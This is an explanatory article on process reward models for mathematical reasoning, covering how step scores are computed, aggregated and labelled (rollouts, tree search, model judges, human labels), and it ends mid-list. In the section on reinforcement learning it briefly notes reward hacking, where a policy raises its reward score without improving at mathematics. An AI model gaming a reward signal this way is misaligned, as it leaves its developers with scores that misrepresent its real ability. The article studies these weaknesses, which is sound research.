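# What step-level (process) reward models reward in mathematical reasoning

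## What a process reward model is and what it is used for

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that takes a problem and a written solution and gives each step of the solution a score, usually between 0 and 1. Researchers developed PRMs mainly for mathematics, where a large language model writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer and an error in one step can make later steps wrong. The older alternative, the outcome reward model (ORM), gives one score to the whole solution. Developers train it on whether the final answer is right. Both kinds of reward model are normally language models with further training on labelled solutions.

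The case for scoring steps is that a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from its experiments. A model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model reached the right answer, 12, so a check of the final answer gives its solution full marks, even though the model wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day".

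### One problem, scored both ways

In a similar problem, a teacher buys 4 boxes of 12 markers, keeps 18 and shares the rest equally among 3 classes. How many markers does each class get? The answer is 10. Suppose a language model writes the solution below. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Step | Text of the step | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 boxes of 12 markers make 4 × 12 = 48 markers. | 0.98 |
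| 2 | She keeps 18, so 48 − 18 = 36 markers are left. | 0.10 |
| 3 | Each class gets 36 ÷ 3 = 12 markers. The answer is 12. | 0.20 |

A good ORM gives the whole solution a single low score, such as 0.05, which does not show where the error is. The PRM's scores drop at step 2, where the subtraction is wrong.

The policy is the language model that writes the solutions. A prefix is the problem together with the steps written so far, so the table contains three prefixes, each one step longer than the last. Layout mostly determines what counts as a step. Uesato and colleagues treated each line as a step, while Qwen, Alibaba's model team, recommends separating steps with a double line break when using its released PRM. A step may therefore contain two inferences or none.

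Step 3 is awkward to label because the division is right and the conclusion follows from step 2, but it is false that each class gets 12 markers. Uesato and colleagues labelled every step after the first major mistake as incorrect. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) label the prefix instead of the isolated step. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too.

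### How the model produces a number

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. A common way to build a PRM is to pick one token that stands for "correct" and one for "incorrect", and to train the model to predict the right one after each step. The step score is then a softmax over the two logits, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, write as

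$$r = \frac{e^{l_+}}{e^{l_+} + e^{l_-}}$$

where $l_+$ is the logit of the "correct" token and $l_-$ that of the "incorrect" one. If the logits after step 2 are 1.0 and 3.2, the score is 2.72 / (2.72 + 24.53), or about 0.10. Only the gap between the logits matters, and equal logits give 0.5. Some developers replace the two tokens with a small classifier on top of the network, which yields a number in the same range.

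The network can score every step in one pass over the solution. It processes text from left to right, so the score of step 2 depends only on the problem, step 1 and step 2. The score is a learned response to the text, not the result of carrying out the subtraction as a calculator would, so any property of the text that correlated with "correct" labels in training can influence it.

### From step scores to a solution score

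To compare whole solutions, a developer has to reduce the step scores to one number. Three rules are common, and for the markers they give quite different results:

- The minimum is 0.10.
- The last step's score is 0.20.
- The product is 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.20, or about 0.02.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, scored each solution by the product of its step scores, which they interpreted as the probability that every step is correct. They note that this slightly penalises solutions with more steps. For example, ten sound steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, while three sound steps scored 0.90 each have a product of 0.73, so the product favours the shorter solution even though its minimum score is lower. In their test, selecting solutions by product solved 78.2% of the problems, only slightly more than the 77.6% solved when selecting by minimum.

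In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that the best rule for turning step scores into a solution score depends on how the PRM's training data was labelled. The product and the minimum worked better when people or another language model had judged each step. The last score worked better when the labels measured how often a continuation from each step reached the right answer. Zhang and colleagues explain that these estimates already account for later steps and depend on one another, so multiplying them makes little sense. However, using only the last score makes a PRM work much like an ORM, because the last step usually contains the final answer.

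### Step validity and step value

That result stems from a difference in what the score is meant to predict, which can be step validity or step value. A step is valid if it is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps. A step's value is the estimated chance that a given policy, continuing from the prefix, reaches the right final answer.

A step's validity and its estimated value can differ in either direction. If the policy continues eight times from the end of step 2 (each sampled continuation is a rollout) and in two of them corrects the subtraction and reaches 10, the step's estimated value is 0.25, even though the step is invalid. If the policy continues eight times from the end of step 1 and reaches a wrong answer in three, that step's estimated value is 0.625, even though the step is valid. A stronger policy would raise both values without changing whether either step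 is valid.

The literature uses "process reward model" (PRM) both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate its value. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is step value. *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also treats its step-level reward model as a value function, trained on labels from Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations of a solution. Zhang and colleagues reserve "PRM" for models of correctness and call the other kind value models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) does the same and warns in a footnote that others do not.

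Human labels also mix a step's validity with whether it helps reach the solution. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark a step as a major mistake if its content was incorrect, or if nobody could reach the solution "without undoing that step". Lightman and colleagues asked labellers to mark a step "positive" only if it was correct and made progress, and "neutral" if it was correct but made none. They then counted neutral steps as positive when scoring, which removes most of the progress requirement.

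A score of 0.6 on an invalid step is a mistake if the model is meant to judge validity, but it may be accurate if the model is meant to estimate value.

### Where the method came from

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and a 70-billion-parameter policy fine-tuned on human-written solutions. The policy produced 96 solutions to each problem, and a reward model helped choose among them. With the ORM, 14.8% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 14.1% with the PRM. Among solutions with a right answer, 4.4% contained a faulty step under the ORM and 3.5% under the PRM, a difference much smaller than the disagreement between annotators.

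That near-tie has at least two explanations. First, the PRM was trained on only 1,560 annotated solutions and started from the ORM's weights, so the two models were bound to be somewhat similar. Second, the ORM learned more than its labels contained. Its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for such a model than working out the answer internally, and they caution that this may be specific to mathematics.

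Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger base model (GPT-4), far more labels and harder problems, taken from the MATH collection of competition questions. They released the labels as PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 human judgements on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Using the PRM to pick one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems gave the right answer 78.2% of the time, more often than using the ORM or a majority vote over the final answers. However, the two reward models had been trained on different solutions, which may have contributed to the difference. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of humans to label them, and the models trained on step labels still did better at every amount of data. They attributed the earlier tie to the small number of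 step labels in the DeepMind experiment.

GSM8K and MATH both date from 2021 and are now easy for the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues reported in January 2025 that a majority vote over eight answers from a 7-billion-parameter model scored 96.7% on GSM8K and 87.1% on MATH. Results on the two sets are still useful for comparing scoring methods, but they show little about what the best policies can solve.

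### Three uses of the score

The simplest use is best-of-N, which samples N complete solutions, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues also tried it on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question. Their PRM picked a correct answer for 72.9% of the questions, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for the majority vote. A common variant adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Uesato and colleagues used this variant because it did slightly better than taking the top solution.

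Guided search uses the PRM's scores before a solution is finished. The policy proposes several candidates for the next step, the PRM scores each one, and the search continues from the best. Beam search keeps several partial solutions instead of one. With five candidates per step, Ma and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, from 78.47% to 86.20% on GSM8K and from 31.16% to 38.58% on MATH. Their baseline was a single solution per problem, so these results do not show whether the search beats a vote that uses the same computation. In early trials by Uesato and colleagues, choosing after every step gave a final-answer error one to two percentage points higher than choosing among finished solutions. Step value makes the most sense as a target in guided search, because a correct step that does not help solve the problem is a poor place to continue from.

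The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts the policy so that its steps score higher. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, another small open model, with a reward at the end of each step. Its accuracy with one solution per problem rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The same training with an ORM, which rewards only the end of the solution, raised accuracy to 81.8% and 31.3%. Errors in the score are riskier here than in best-of-N because the policy changes in response to them and can raise its reward without getting better at mathematics, which is known as reward hacking.

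### What makes a feature spurious

In all three uses, the score may depend on properties of a step that don't affect whether it is sound. A property is a spurious feature if changing it would change the step's score while the step's validity stays the same. This generalises Zheng and colleagues' definition of length bias as the change in a PRM's output when a step's length varies but its meaning and correctness stay the same.

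In the markers example, one could replace step 1 with "To find the total, we multiply the number of boxes, 4, by the number of markers in each box, 12, which gives 48." The claim is the same and still true, so any change in the score would come from the wording or length.

Showing this requires comparing the scores of two versions of the same step and checking that the rewrite did not change the mathematics. A correlation between length and score would not be enough. Very short steps often fail to convey any valid reasoning, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so even a PRM that tracked validity perfectly might score them lower on average.

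The definition also depends on validity, which matters for PRMs trained on step value. A fuller restatement of step 1 might help a weak policy keep track of the quantities and reach the correct answer more often. The step value would then be higher, and a score that rose with it would predict it accurately. But the wording would still be a spurious feature for anyone who uses the score to judge whether the step is valid.

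## How tree search turns final answers into step labels

Human judgements of individual steps are expensive, but most training problems come with a known final answer. Many developers therefore derive step labels by counting how many rollouts from each prefix reach that answer. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), also used in game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, arranges the rollouts in a tree and runs more of them from the branches that look promising.

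### How Ma and colleagues built their trees

Ma and colleagues grew one tree per problem, using problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. The root is the problem, and each node below it is a partial solution one step longer than its parent. Two instances of Llama-3-8B-Instruct worked together to write each step. The "agent" described the next step in words and was told not to calculate. The "world model" then carried out that description with equations.

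The search ran for 500 iterations on each problem, and each iteration has four phases:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search moves down the tree, choosing one child at each level by a formula, until it reaches a node without children.
2. **Expansion.** The agent proposes six different next steps from that node and the world model works each of them out, which adds six children.
3. **Rollout.** The two models continue from a new child until they reach an answer or the tree's depth limit of eight. The rollout scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
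4. **Back-propagation.** The search goes back up the path and updates the number of visits and the number of successes at every node on it.

The same answer can be written in different ways, so Ma and colleagues fine-tuned another model, based on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, to decide whether an answer was correct. They used the same checker when they evaluated their reward models, so any systematic mistake it makes affects both the labels and the reported accuracies.

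The selection formula is the Upper Confidence Bound for Trees (UCT). From a node $s$, the search moves to the child $s'$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{c(s')}{N(s')} + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s')}}$$

where $c$ counts successes, $N$ counts visits and $w$ is the exploration weight, which Ma and colleagues set to 1. The first term is the child's success rate so far. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the child collects visits.

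For example, a parent with 20 visits might have two children, among others, with different records: child A has 6 successes in 10 visits, and child B has 2 in 4.

- A scores 6/10 + √(ln 20 / 10) = 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15.
- B scores 2/4 + √(ln 20 / 4) = 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37.

The search selects B despite its lower success rate because four visits are too few to estimate that rate reliably. If B's next two rollouts both fail, its score drops to 1.05 while A's stays at about 1.16, so the search then selects A. A third child with a single visit would have a bonus of 1.73 at the start and would score higher than both, even if its only rollout had failed.

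### From node values to preference pairs

When the iterations end, each node has an estimated value, which is its successes divided by its visits. Ma and colleagues paired nodes from the same tree that had different values and trained their reward models to score the higher-valued node above the other, rather than to predict the values themselves. This training teaches the models to rank steps, so a step with a score of 0.6 does not necessarily lead to the right answer 60% of the time.

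They kept a pair only if the two values differed by more than 0.7, to strengthen the preferences. Because values lie between 0 and 1, the preferred node must have a value above 0.7 and the rejected node a value below 0.3. Steps with values from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore never enter the training data.

This removes most near-ties, which probably include pairs with subtle errors. Suppose a correct step has a value of 0.9 and the same step with a sign error has a value of 0.5, because the policy recovers from the error half the time. The gap is only 0.4, so the pair is removed, even though such pairs would train a model to detect sign errors. The remaining pairs contrast steps that usually lead to a correct answer with steps that usually don't. Problems that the policy nearly always solves, or nearly always fails, contribute few pairs.

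### Why the preferred step can be the invalid one

The search only records how the rollouts ended, so the label measures step value and not validity.

The markers problem from the previous section shows how far a step's rollout success rate can diverge from its correctness. After a correct first step (4 × 12 = 48 markers), suppose the search compares two candidates for the second step. One subtracts wrongly and states that 48 − 18 = 36. The other sets up a correct equation, 3x + 18 = 48, where x is the number of markers per class. If the policy usually rechecks subtractions, it may recover from the first candidate in 9 of 10 rollouts. If it is poor at algebra, it may solve the equation in only 1 of 10. The gap of 0.8 is large enough for the pair to pass the filter, so the reward model is trained to score the false statement above the true one. These rollout counts are invented, but nothing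 in the procedure prevents such a case.

If the policy were better at algebra, the second candidate might succeed 19 times out of 20, and the preference would disappear. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this policy-dependent label noise and distinguishes false positives, where the policy later corrects an invalid step, from false negatives, where the policy makes a mistake after a valid one.

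### What uneven visits do to the labels

UCT gives some nodes many visits and others very few. With six children per expansion, a full tree would have 216 nodes at the third level and 1,296 at the fourth, so 500 iterations with one rollout each could not reach every fourth-level node. A node with a single visit has an estimated value of 0 or 1, whatever its true value.

The 0.7 filter does little about this. If two steps each have a true value of 0.5 and their rollouts are independent, their estimated values after one visit each differ by more than 0.7 half the time. With three visits each, the chance is about 3%, and with ten it is about 0.04%. A minimum number of visits would exclude most of these accidental pairs, but the settings that Ma and colleagues list do not include one.

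Uneven visits also change what the search estimates. Suppose the policy can continue a prefix in two ways, each equally likely, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%. The policy's chance of success from the prefix is 0.5. UCT sends more visits to the better continuation, and if 15 of 20 visits go there, the estimated value of the prefix is about 0.7. The estimate has moved from the policy's success rate alone towards the rate it could achieve with the help of search. That may suit a reward model meant for guided search, but it is a less direct judgement of the prefix itself.

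The settings may also have affected the trained models. Ma and colleagues noticed that search with their reward models tended towards shorter solutions, although they had not built in a length preference. They suspect that the tree search did not exploit its best branches enough, and they leave the question to later work. The depth limit could be another cause. A rollout that has not reached an answer by the eighth level presumably counts as a failure, so a prefix that has already used many steps has fewer left to reach one.

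### Labelling without a tree

Much of this work descends from the simpler method in *Math-Shepherd*, which cuts finished solutions into steps and runs the same number of rollouts from the end of every step. Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step from Llemma-7B, a small mathematics model, and labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. They defined a soft label, which is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer, and a hard label, which is 1 if at least one rollout reaches it and 0 otherwise.

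Two of the eight rollouts from the wrong subtraction in the markers solution still reach the correct answer, so the step has a soft label of 0.25 but a hard label of 1, the same as a correct step.

If a step's true value is $v$, the chance that at least one of $N$ rollouts succeeds is $1 - (1 - v)^N$. For an invalid step that the policy repairs one time in ten, this is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. More rollouts therefore make an invalid step's hard label more likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues saw this when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter model running the rollouts, hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time at four rollouts, and agreement fell as they added more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels. Choosing between hard and soft labels made no substantial difference to the trained PRM, though,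 and the sample was small and came from easy problems.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), a study of reward models for problems that include images, uses the same binomial reasoning to derive that a positive label is least reliable when only a few rollouts succeeded.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much the labels depend on the model that runs the rollouts. They trained this model once on the normal GSM8K training set and once on the same set without the questions that their 160 test steps came from. Without those questions, its labels matched the human labels markedly less well. They conclude that a model should learn the questions before it labels solutions to them. This is sensible advice for getting better labels, but a step's validity cannot depend on which questions the model has seen.

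Tree search has two advantages over running an equal number of rollouts from each step of a finished solution. It reuses each rollout to update every node on its path, and it produces competing steps from the same prefix. With equal rollouts, however, every label is based on the same number of samples.

### Where rollout labels go wrong

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the errors directly in *SCAN*. They used ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. With each of four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, they ran eight rollouts per step and compared the human mark with the first step from which every rollout failed. They also sampled 16 complete solutions per question from each model to measure how often it solved the question unaided.

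Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from questions the model rarely solved, because a model that cannot finish a problem fails even from correct prefixes. With the stronger Qwen model, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on questions it usually solved, where it could repair a mistake and continue. With the Llama model, these late labels were spread more evenly across questions. Overall, labels were more accurate on questions the model could solve, and wrong labels there were usually a step or two too late.

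So a stronger model does not simply give better labels. It removes false alarms on valid steps, but it also repairs more invalid ones.

Ding and colleagues correct for the model's ability by dividing each step's success rate by the success rate on the whole question, capped at 1. If a model solves a question 40% of the time and succeeds from a given prefix 30% of the time, the corrected label is 0.75. They apply this softer label only to the last few steps before the detected error, where late detection is most likely, and they train only on questions that the model solves often enough.

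They report that this raises the F1 score on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1. This score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the PRM finds the first error in a flawed solution, and how often it accepts a flawless one. However, 19.9 is also the score that Jia and colleagues list for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as a critic with no PRM training. In their comparison, a PRM trained by the *SCAN* method scored 29.1, against 27.8 for one trained with *Math-Shepherd* labels. The gain from 19.9 probably comes more from fresh training data and the choice of questions than from the correction formula.

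### Rollouts, a model judge and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of step labels by training PRMs from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For their own rollout data, they used 860,000 solutions, with eight rollouts per step and hard labels. They then had a larger general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge each step of the same solutions, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. For human labels, they used OpenAI's PRM800K. The F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench, which range from grade-school to olympiad problems, were as follows.

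| Source of the step labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, own data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

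Rollout labels gave the best result on the easiest problems and by far the worst on the hardest. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' own rollout labels accepted only 41.3% of the flawless solutions, which lowered its F1 score, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1%. This could have happened if rollouts often failed from valid steps on hard problems, as they did in Ding and colleagues' measurements, and so trained the PRM to reject those steps.

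The comparison between rollouts and the judge is the cleanest because both methods labeled the same solutions. The human labels in PRM800K are for different solutions, written by OpenAI's models. PRM800K also has some advantage on ProcessBench because humans marked the first errors there too. Even so, human labels gave the best ProcessBench results with less than a third of the data, although they covered only MATH problems. The ranking reversed, by small margins, when Zhang and colleagues used the PRMs to select among eight solutions.

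### The consensus filter

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources with a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the judge place the first error at the same step or both find none. In the markers solution, a competent judge marks step 2. Two rollouts from step 2 still reached the correct answer, so its hard label is positive. The first step from which all rollouts fail is probably step 3, which states the wrong answer. The two sources disagree, so the filter discards the solution.

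About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on the solutions that passed did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Ma and colleagues' 0.7 threshold and the consensus filter both discard doubtful data, but they test for different things. A large gap in value doesn't show which step is valid, so the false subtraction with nine recoveries passes the threshold. The consensus filter would reject it if the judge noticed the error. Value and validity agree on most of the data that remains. Errors that the judge misses and the policy later repairs still get through, and the discarded 60% must include many of the cases that would teach a PRM to distinguish value from validity.

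Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of a step's eight rollouts should have to succeed for the step to be labeled correct. Results worsened steadily as they raised the threshold from one to seven, so the best rule was to count a step as correct if any rollout succeeds. This is compatible with the finding that positives with few successes are the least reliable, because a stricter rule also turns valid steps on hard problems into negatives, and on this evidence that does more harm.

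Hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterward. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or incorrect, so labeling a correct step 0.6 only makes that distinction less clear.

For their released models, they labelled about 3 million solutions by rollouts and kept the 1.5 million that passed the filter. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench. The judge that helped label its data scored only 61.2 when asked to find the errors itself, so the PRM did not merely copy the judge. The filter requires a capable judge as well as millions of rollouts, and two methods from 2026 try to avoid these requirements.

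### The weakest-link method

Jia and colleagues use the final answer but no rollouts and no judge. They start from the principle that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is. The PRM outputs an error probability $p_t$ for each prefix, and a pooling formula turns these into one error probability for the whole solution:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

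Training compares $\hat{p}$ with a single label, which is 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The prefixes that the PRM scores as most likely to be wrong get the largest weights. Raising the temperature $\alpha$ evens out the weights, so $\hat{p}$ moves from the maximum score when $\alpha$ is very small to the plain average when it is very large.

For the markers solution, let the error probabilities of the three steps be 0.02, 0.90 and 0.80. The maximum is 0.90 and the average is 0.57. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights are 0.18, 0.43 and 0.39, which gives a pooled value of 0.70. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the pooled value is 0.86. Because the final answer is wrong, training raises all three probabilities, the second one most. Training on other solutions should lower the first step's probability again, because many solutions that begin with "4 × 12 = 48" end correctly.

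Jia and colleagues tried taking the maximum, which follows the principle most directly. The PRM quickly turned into an outcome reward model, with meaningful output only at the last prefix and a trivial value everywhere else. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so a model can satisfy the training objective using that prefix alone. The softer weights prevent this by giving every prefix some influence on the result.

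Jia and colleagues prove that, with a small enough $\alpha$, the training loss is lowest when the PRM labels every prefix correctly. The proof requires two conditions. The first limits how much more often an error-free prefix may occur in wrong solutions than in right ones. This brings back some dependence on the policy, because a valid but difficult opening may nearly always lead to a wrong answer in the data. The second is that a solution has a right answer exactly when it contains no error. The face-mask solution that Uesato and colleagues found violates this condition because its answer is right but its steps are nonsensical. Training on it lowers the error probability that the PRM assigns to every prefix of the solution, including the nonsensical ones.

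With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base, the method averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench. The next best method was PQM, which learns a ranking of steps from estimated error positions, at 38.1. OmegaPRM, which gets its labels from tree search, reached 30.8. The lead was larger with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but the 7-billion-parameter version fell behind PQM on the two hardest parts of the benchmark. Jia and colleagues also chose the temperature $\alpha = 1$ by its score on ProcessBench's MATH part, so human step labels influenced that setting and the MATH result is not independent of them. At that temperature, no prefix can weigh more than 2.72 times as much as another, which is closer to averaging than the proof suggests.

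Jia and colleagues also took human-labelled solutions from PRM800K and reduced the step labels to one label per solution, which was "correct" only if the solution had no errors. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a PRM trained on these single labels came close to one trained on all the step labels. The pooling can evidently locate errors when the solution label is accurate, so much of the gap to human labels likely comes from using final answers as a stand-in for sound reasoning.

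### Labels without final answers

Gadetsky and colleagues also train a PRM without final answers. Their unsupervised PRM learns from the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to the verdicts "+" and "−" after each step. For each candidate first error, they put "+" after every earlier step and "−" after the erroneous one, then score the candidate by the probability the language model gives those marks.

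Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.4 after step 2 and 0.7 after step 3. An error at step 2 then has a score of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, while a solution without errors has 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.25, so step 2 is the better guess. (Gadetsky and colleagues add logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same order.)

Scoring one solution at a time in this way is a form of LLM-as-a-judge. The new element is scoring about 13 solutions together in one long text. The marks proposed for earlier solutions act as examples for later ones, and a set of marks gets a high joint score if it forms a consistent pattern. Reinforcement learning then trains the PRM to propose sets with high joint scores.

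The joint score can be high for trivial labelings, where every solution is labeled wrong at the first step or none is labeled as containing an error, because the language model continues the pattern. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when roughly three quarters or more of the proposals in a batch are of these two kinds. They also reward the PRM for keeping its guesses spread out, since without enough of this reward it settled on near-certain predictions too early in training.

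They used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct both to compute the scores and as the base of the PRM, and trained on the PRM800K solutions with the labels removed. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 for a supervised PRM on the same data. On ProcessBench, the F1 score was 58.3 on GSM8K and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, compared with 49.8 and 26.6 for the same language model judging solutions one at a time. Zhang and colleagues' PRM, trained on PRM800K with human labels, scored 68.2 and 44.3. Its base model was smaller but specialised in mathematics.

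For the "+" and "−" verdicts, the language model is told to judge whether the step itself is mathematically correct. Unlike with rollouts, no policy has to finish the solution. The method assumes that the language model already recognises valid steps often enough that a consistent set of marks is mostly correct. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the choice of base model, and suggest that a stronger model could supply the scores for a smaller PRM. But if the scoring model consistently mistakes a certain kind of error for correct mathematics, marks that accept the error will also be consistent, and there is no final answer to check them against.

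## Removing the prose from the reward model's input

A written solution mixes explanation with calculation. In the markers problem, "subtract the markers she keeps" is explanation and 48 − 18 = 30 is calculation. Ma and colleagues asked which of the two a PRM needs to score a step. They drew on an argument from cognitive science that human reasoning does not necessarily rely on language, and pointed out that a skilled mathematician can check an expression without putting anything into words. They hypothesized that a language model can likewise learn to score mathematics from the equations alone.

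To test this, they trained several reward models on preference pairs from the same tree searches, removing a different part of the input for each. They then compared how well the models guided a search.

### How the steps divide

The tree search already produces each step in two parts, a prose instruction and then its calculation. Ma and colleagues call the prose the "thought". They write $T_k$ for the thought in step $k$ and $E_k$ for its equations. The state after step $i$ is everything written up to that point:

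$$s_i = (T_0, E_0, T_1, E_1, \dots, T_i, E_i)$$

The next thought, $T_{i+1}$, is the policy's action in this state. Carrying out the calculation then produces $E_{i+1}$ and completes the new state.

The first two steps of the faulty markers solution might divide like this (the thoughts are invented).

| Step | Thought | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the total number of markers in the boxes. | 4 × 12 = 48 |
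| 2 | Subtract the markers that the teacher keeps. | 48 − 18 = 36 |

The "math only" input excludes the thoughts but may still contain some words. The prompt instructs the calculating model to include an equation and, on GSM8K, to end with "The answer is" and a number. The paper's text does not specify whether the words in its replies were removed.

### The four reward models

Each reward model is a function of a different part of the solution:

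- **Full context:** $V_1(T_0, E_0, \dots, T_i, E_i)$
- **Math only:** $V_2(E_0, \dots, E_i)$
- **Newest equation only:** $V_3(E_i)$
- **Next thought:** $Q(T_0, E_0, \dots, T_i, E_i, T_{i+1})$

Ma and colleagues abbreviate these as FC-SRM, MO-SRM, SSMO-SRM (for "single-step math-only") and NT-SRM. $V$ is the value of a state, and $Q$ is the value of taking an action in a state. At step 2 of the markers solution, the math-only model receives "4 × 12 = 48" and "48 − 18 = 36", and the newest-equation model receives only "48 − 18 = 36". The next-thought model receives all of step 1 and the instruction to subtract, but not "48 − 18 = 36".

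A reward model can detect only the errors that its input reveals. Suppose the instruction to subtract is correct, but the calculation goes wrong in one of three ways.

| Equation in step 2 | What went wrong | What reveals the error |
|---|---|---|
| 48 − 18 = 36 | The subtraction is wrong. | The equation itself |
| 84 − 18 = 66 | The digits of 48 are swapped. | The equation in step 1 |
| 48 + 18 = 66 | The operation is wrong. | The thought or the problem |

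The newest-equation model can detect only the wrong subtraction. The next-thought model can detect none of these errors, because it gives its score before the calculation exists.

### Accuracy with each model

Ma and colleagues trained each variant twice, once from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, which specialises in mathematics, and once from Qwen2-7B, a general model. They then used each trained model to guide a greedy search on the test problems. At each step, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated five candidates, and the search kept only the one the reward model scored highest. The baseline is a single solution per problem.

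| Reward model | GSM8K, % (gain) | MATH, % (gain) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 78.47 | 31.16 |
| *Trained from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base* | | |
| Full context | 86.20 (+7.73) | 38.58 (+7.42) |
| Math only | 85.82 (+7.35) | 39.64 (+8.48) |
| Newest equation only | 82.11 (+3.64) | 37.46 (+6.30) |
| Next thought | 79.38 (+0.91) | 30.98 (−0.18) |
| *Trained from Qwen2-7B* | | |
| Full context | 82.94 (+4.47) | 35.58 (+4.42) |
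| Math only | 83.78 (+5.31) | 35.10 (+3.94) |
| Newest equation only | 81.65 (+3.18) | 33.08 (+1.92) |
| Next thought | 81.73 (+3.26) | 31.40 (+0.24) |

Removing the thoughts made little difference. The math-only model did slightly better than the full-context model in two of the four comparisons and slightly worse in the other two. During training, these two models learned to rank the preference pairs about equally well, while the next-thought models had trouble learning the preferences at all.

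Ma and colleagues used t-tests to compare full-context input with math-only input. On GSM8K, the p-values were 0.89 with DeepSeek-Math and 0.86 with Qwen2. On MATH, they were 0.45 and 0.44. All four are far above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The math-only model trained from DeepSeek-Math also helped a much larger policy, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, raising its accuracy from 90.37% to 92.95% on GSM8K and from 48.48% to 54.12% on MATH. These gains are smaller in points than those of the 8-billion-parameter policy, but the larger policy had fewer errors to remove. The search eliminated 11% of the larger policy's wrong answers on MATH and 27% on GSM8K, compared with 12% and 34% for the smaller policy. The preference pairs all came from the smaller policy, so what the reward model learned from them was not specific to that policy. Ma and colleagues take the transfer as further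 evidence that the models can rely on mathematical language alone. However, they don't report results for the larger policy guided by a full-context model, so the result does not show whether prose would have helped there.

A wider search added little on MATH. Scoring ten candidates per step instead of five raised the math-only model's accuracy from 39.64% to 40.06%, and keeping three partial solutions instead of one raised it to 40.24%. On GSM8K, scoring ten candidates made almost no difference (85.90%), but keeping three partial solutions raised accuracy to 88.17%.

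The base model also mattered. Llama-3-8B made a worse math-only reward model than DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, Qwen2-7B or Llemma-7B, even though it is good at mathematics. Ma and colleagues could not explain this, but they suggest that models may have difficulty assessing themselves, since a Llama-3-8B model also wrote the solutions. Repeating the comparison with solutions from a different policy would test this. If Llama-3-8B still came last, self-assessment could not be the reason.

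### What Ma and colleagues conclude

Ma and colleagues draw three conclusions:

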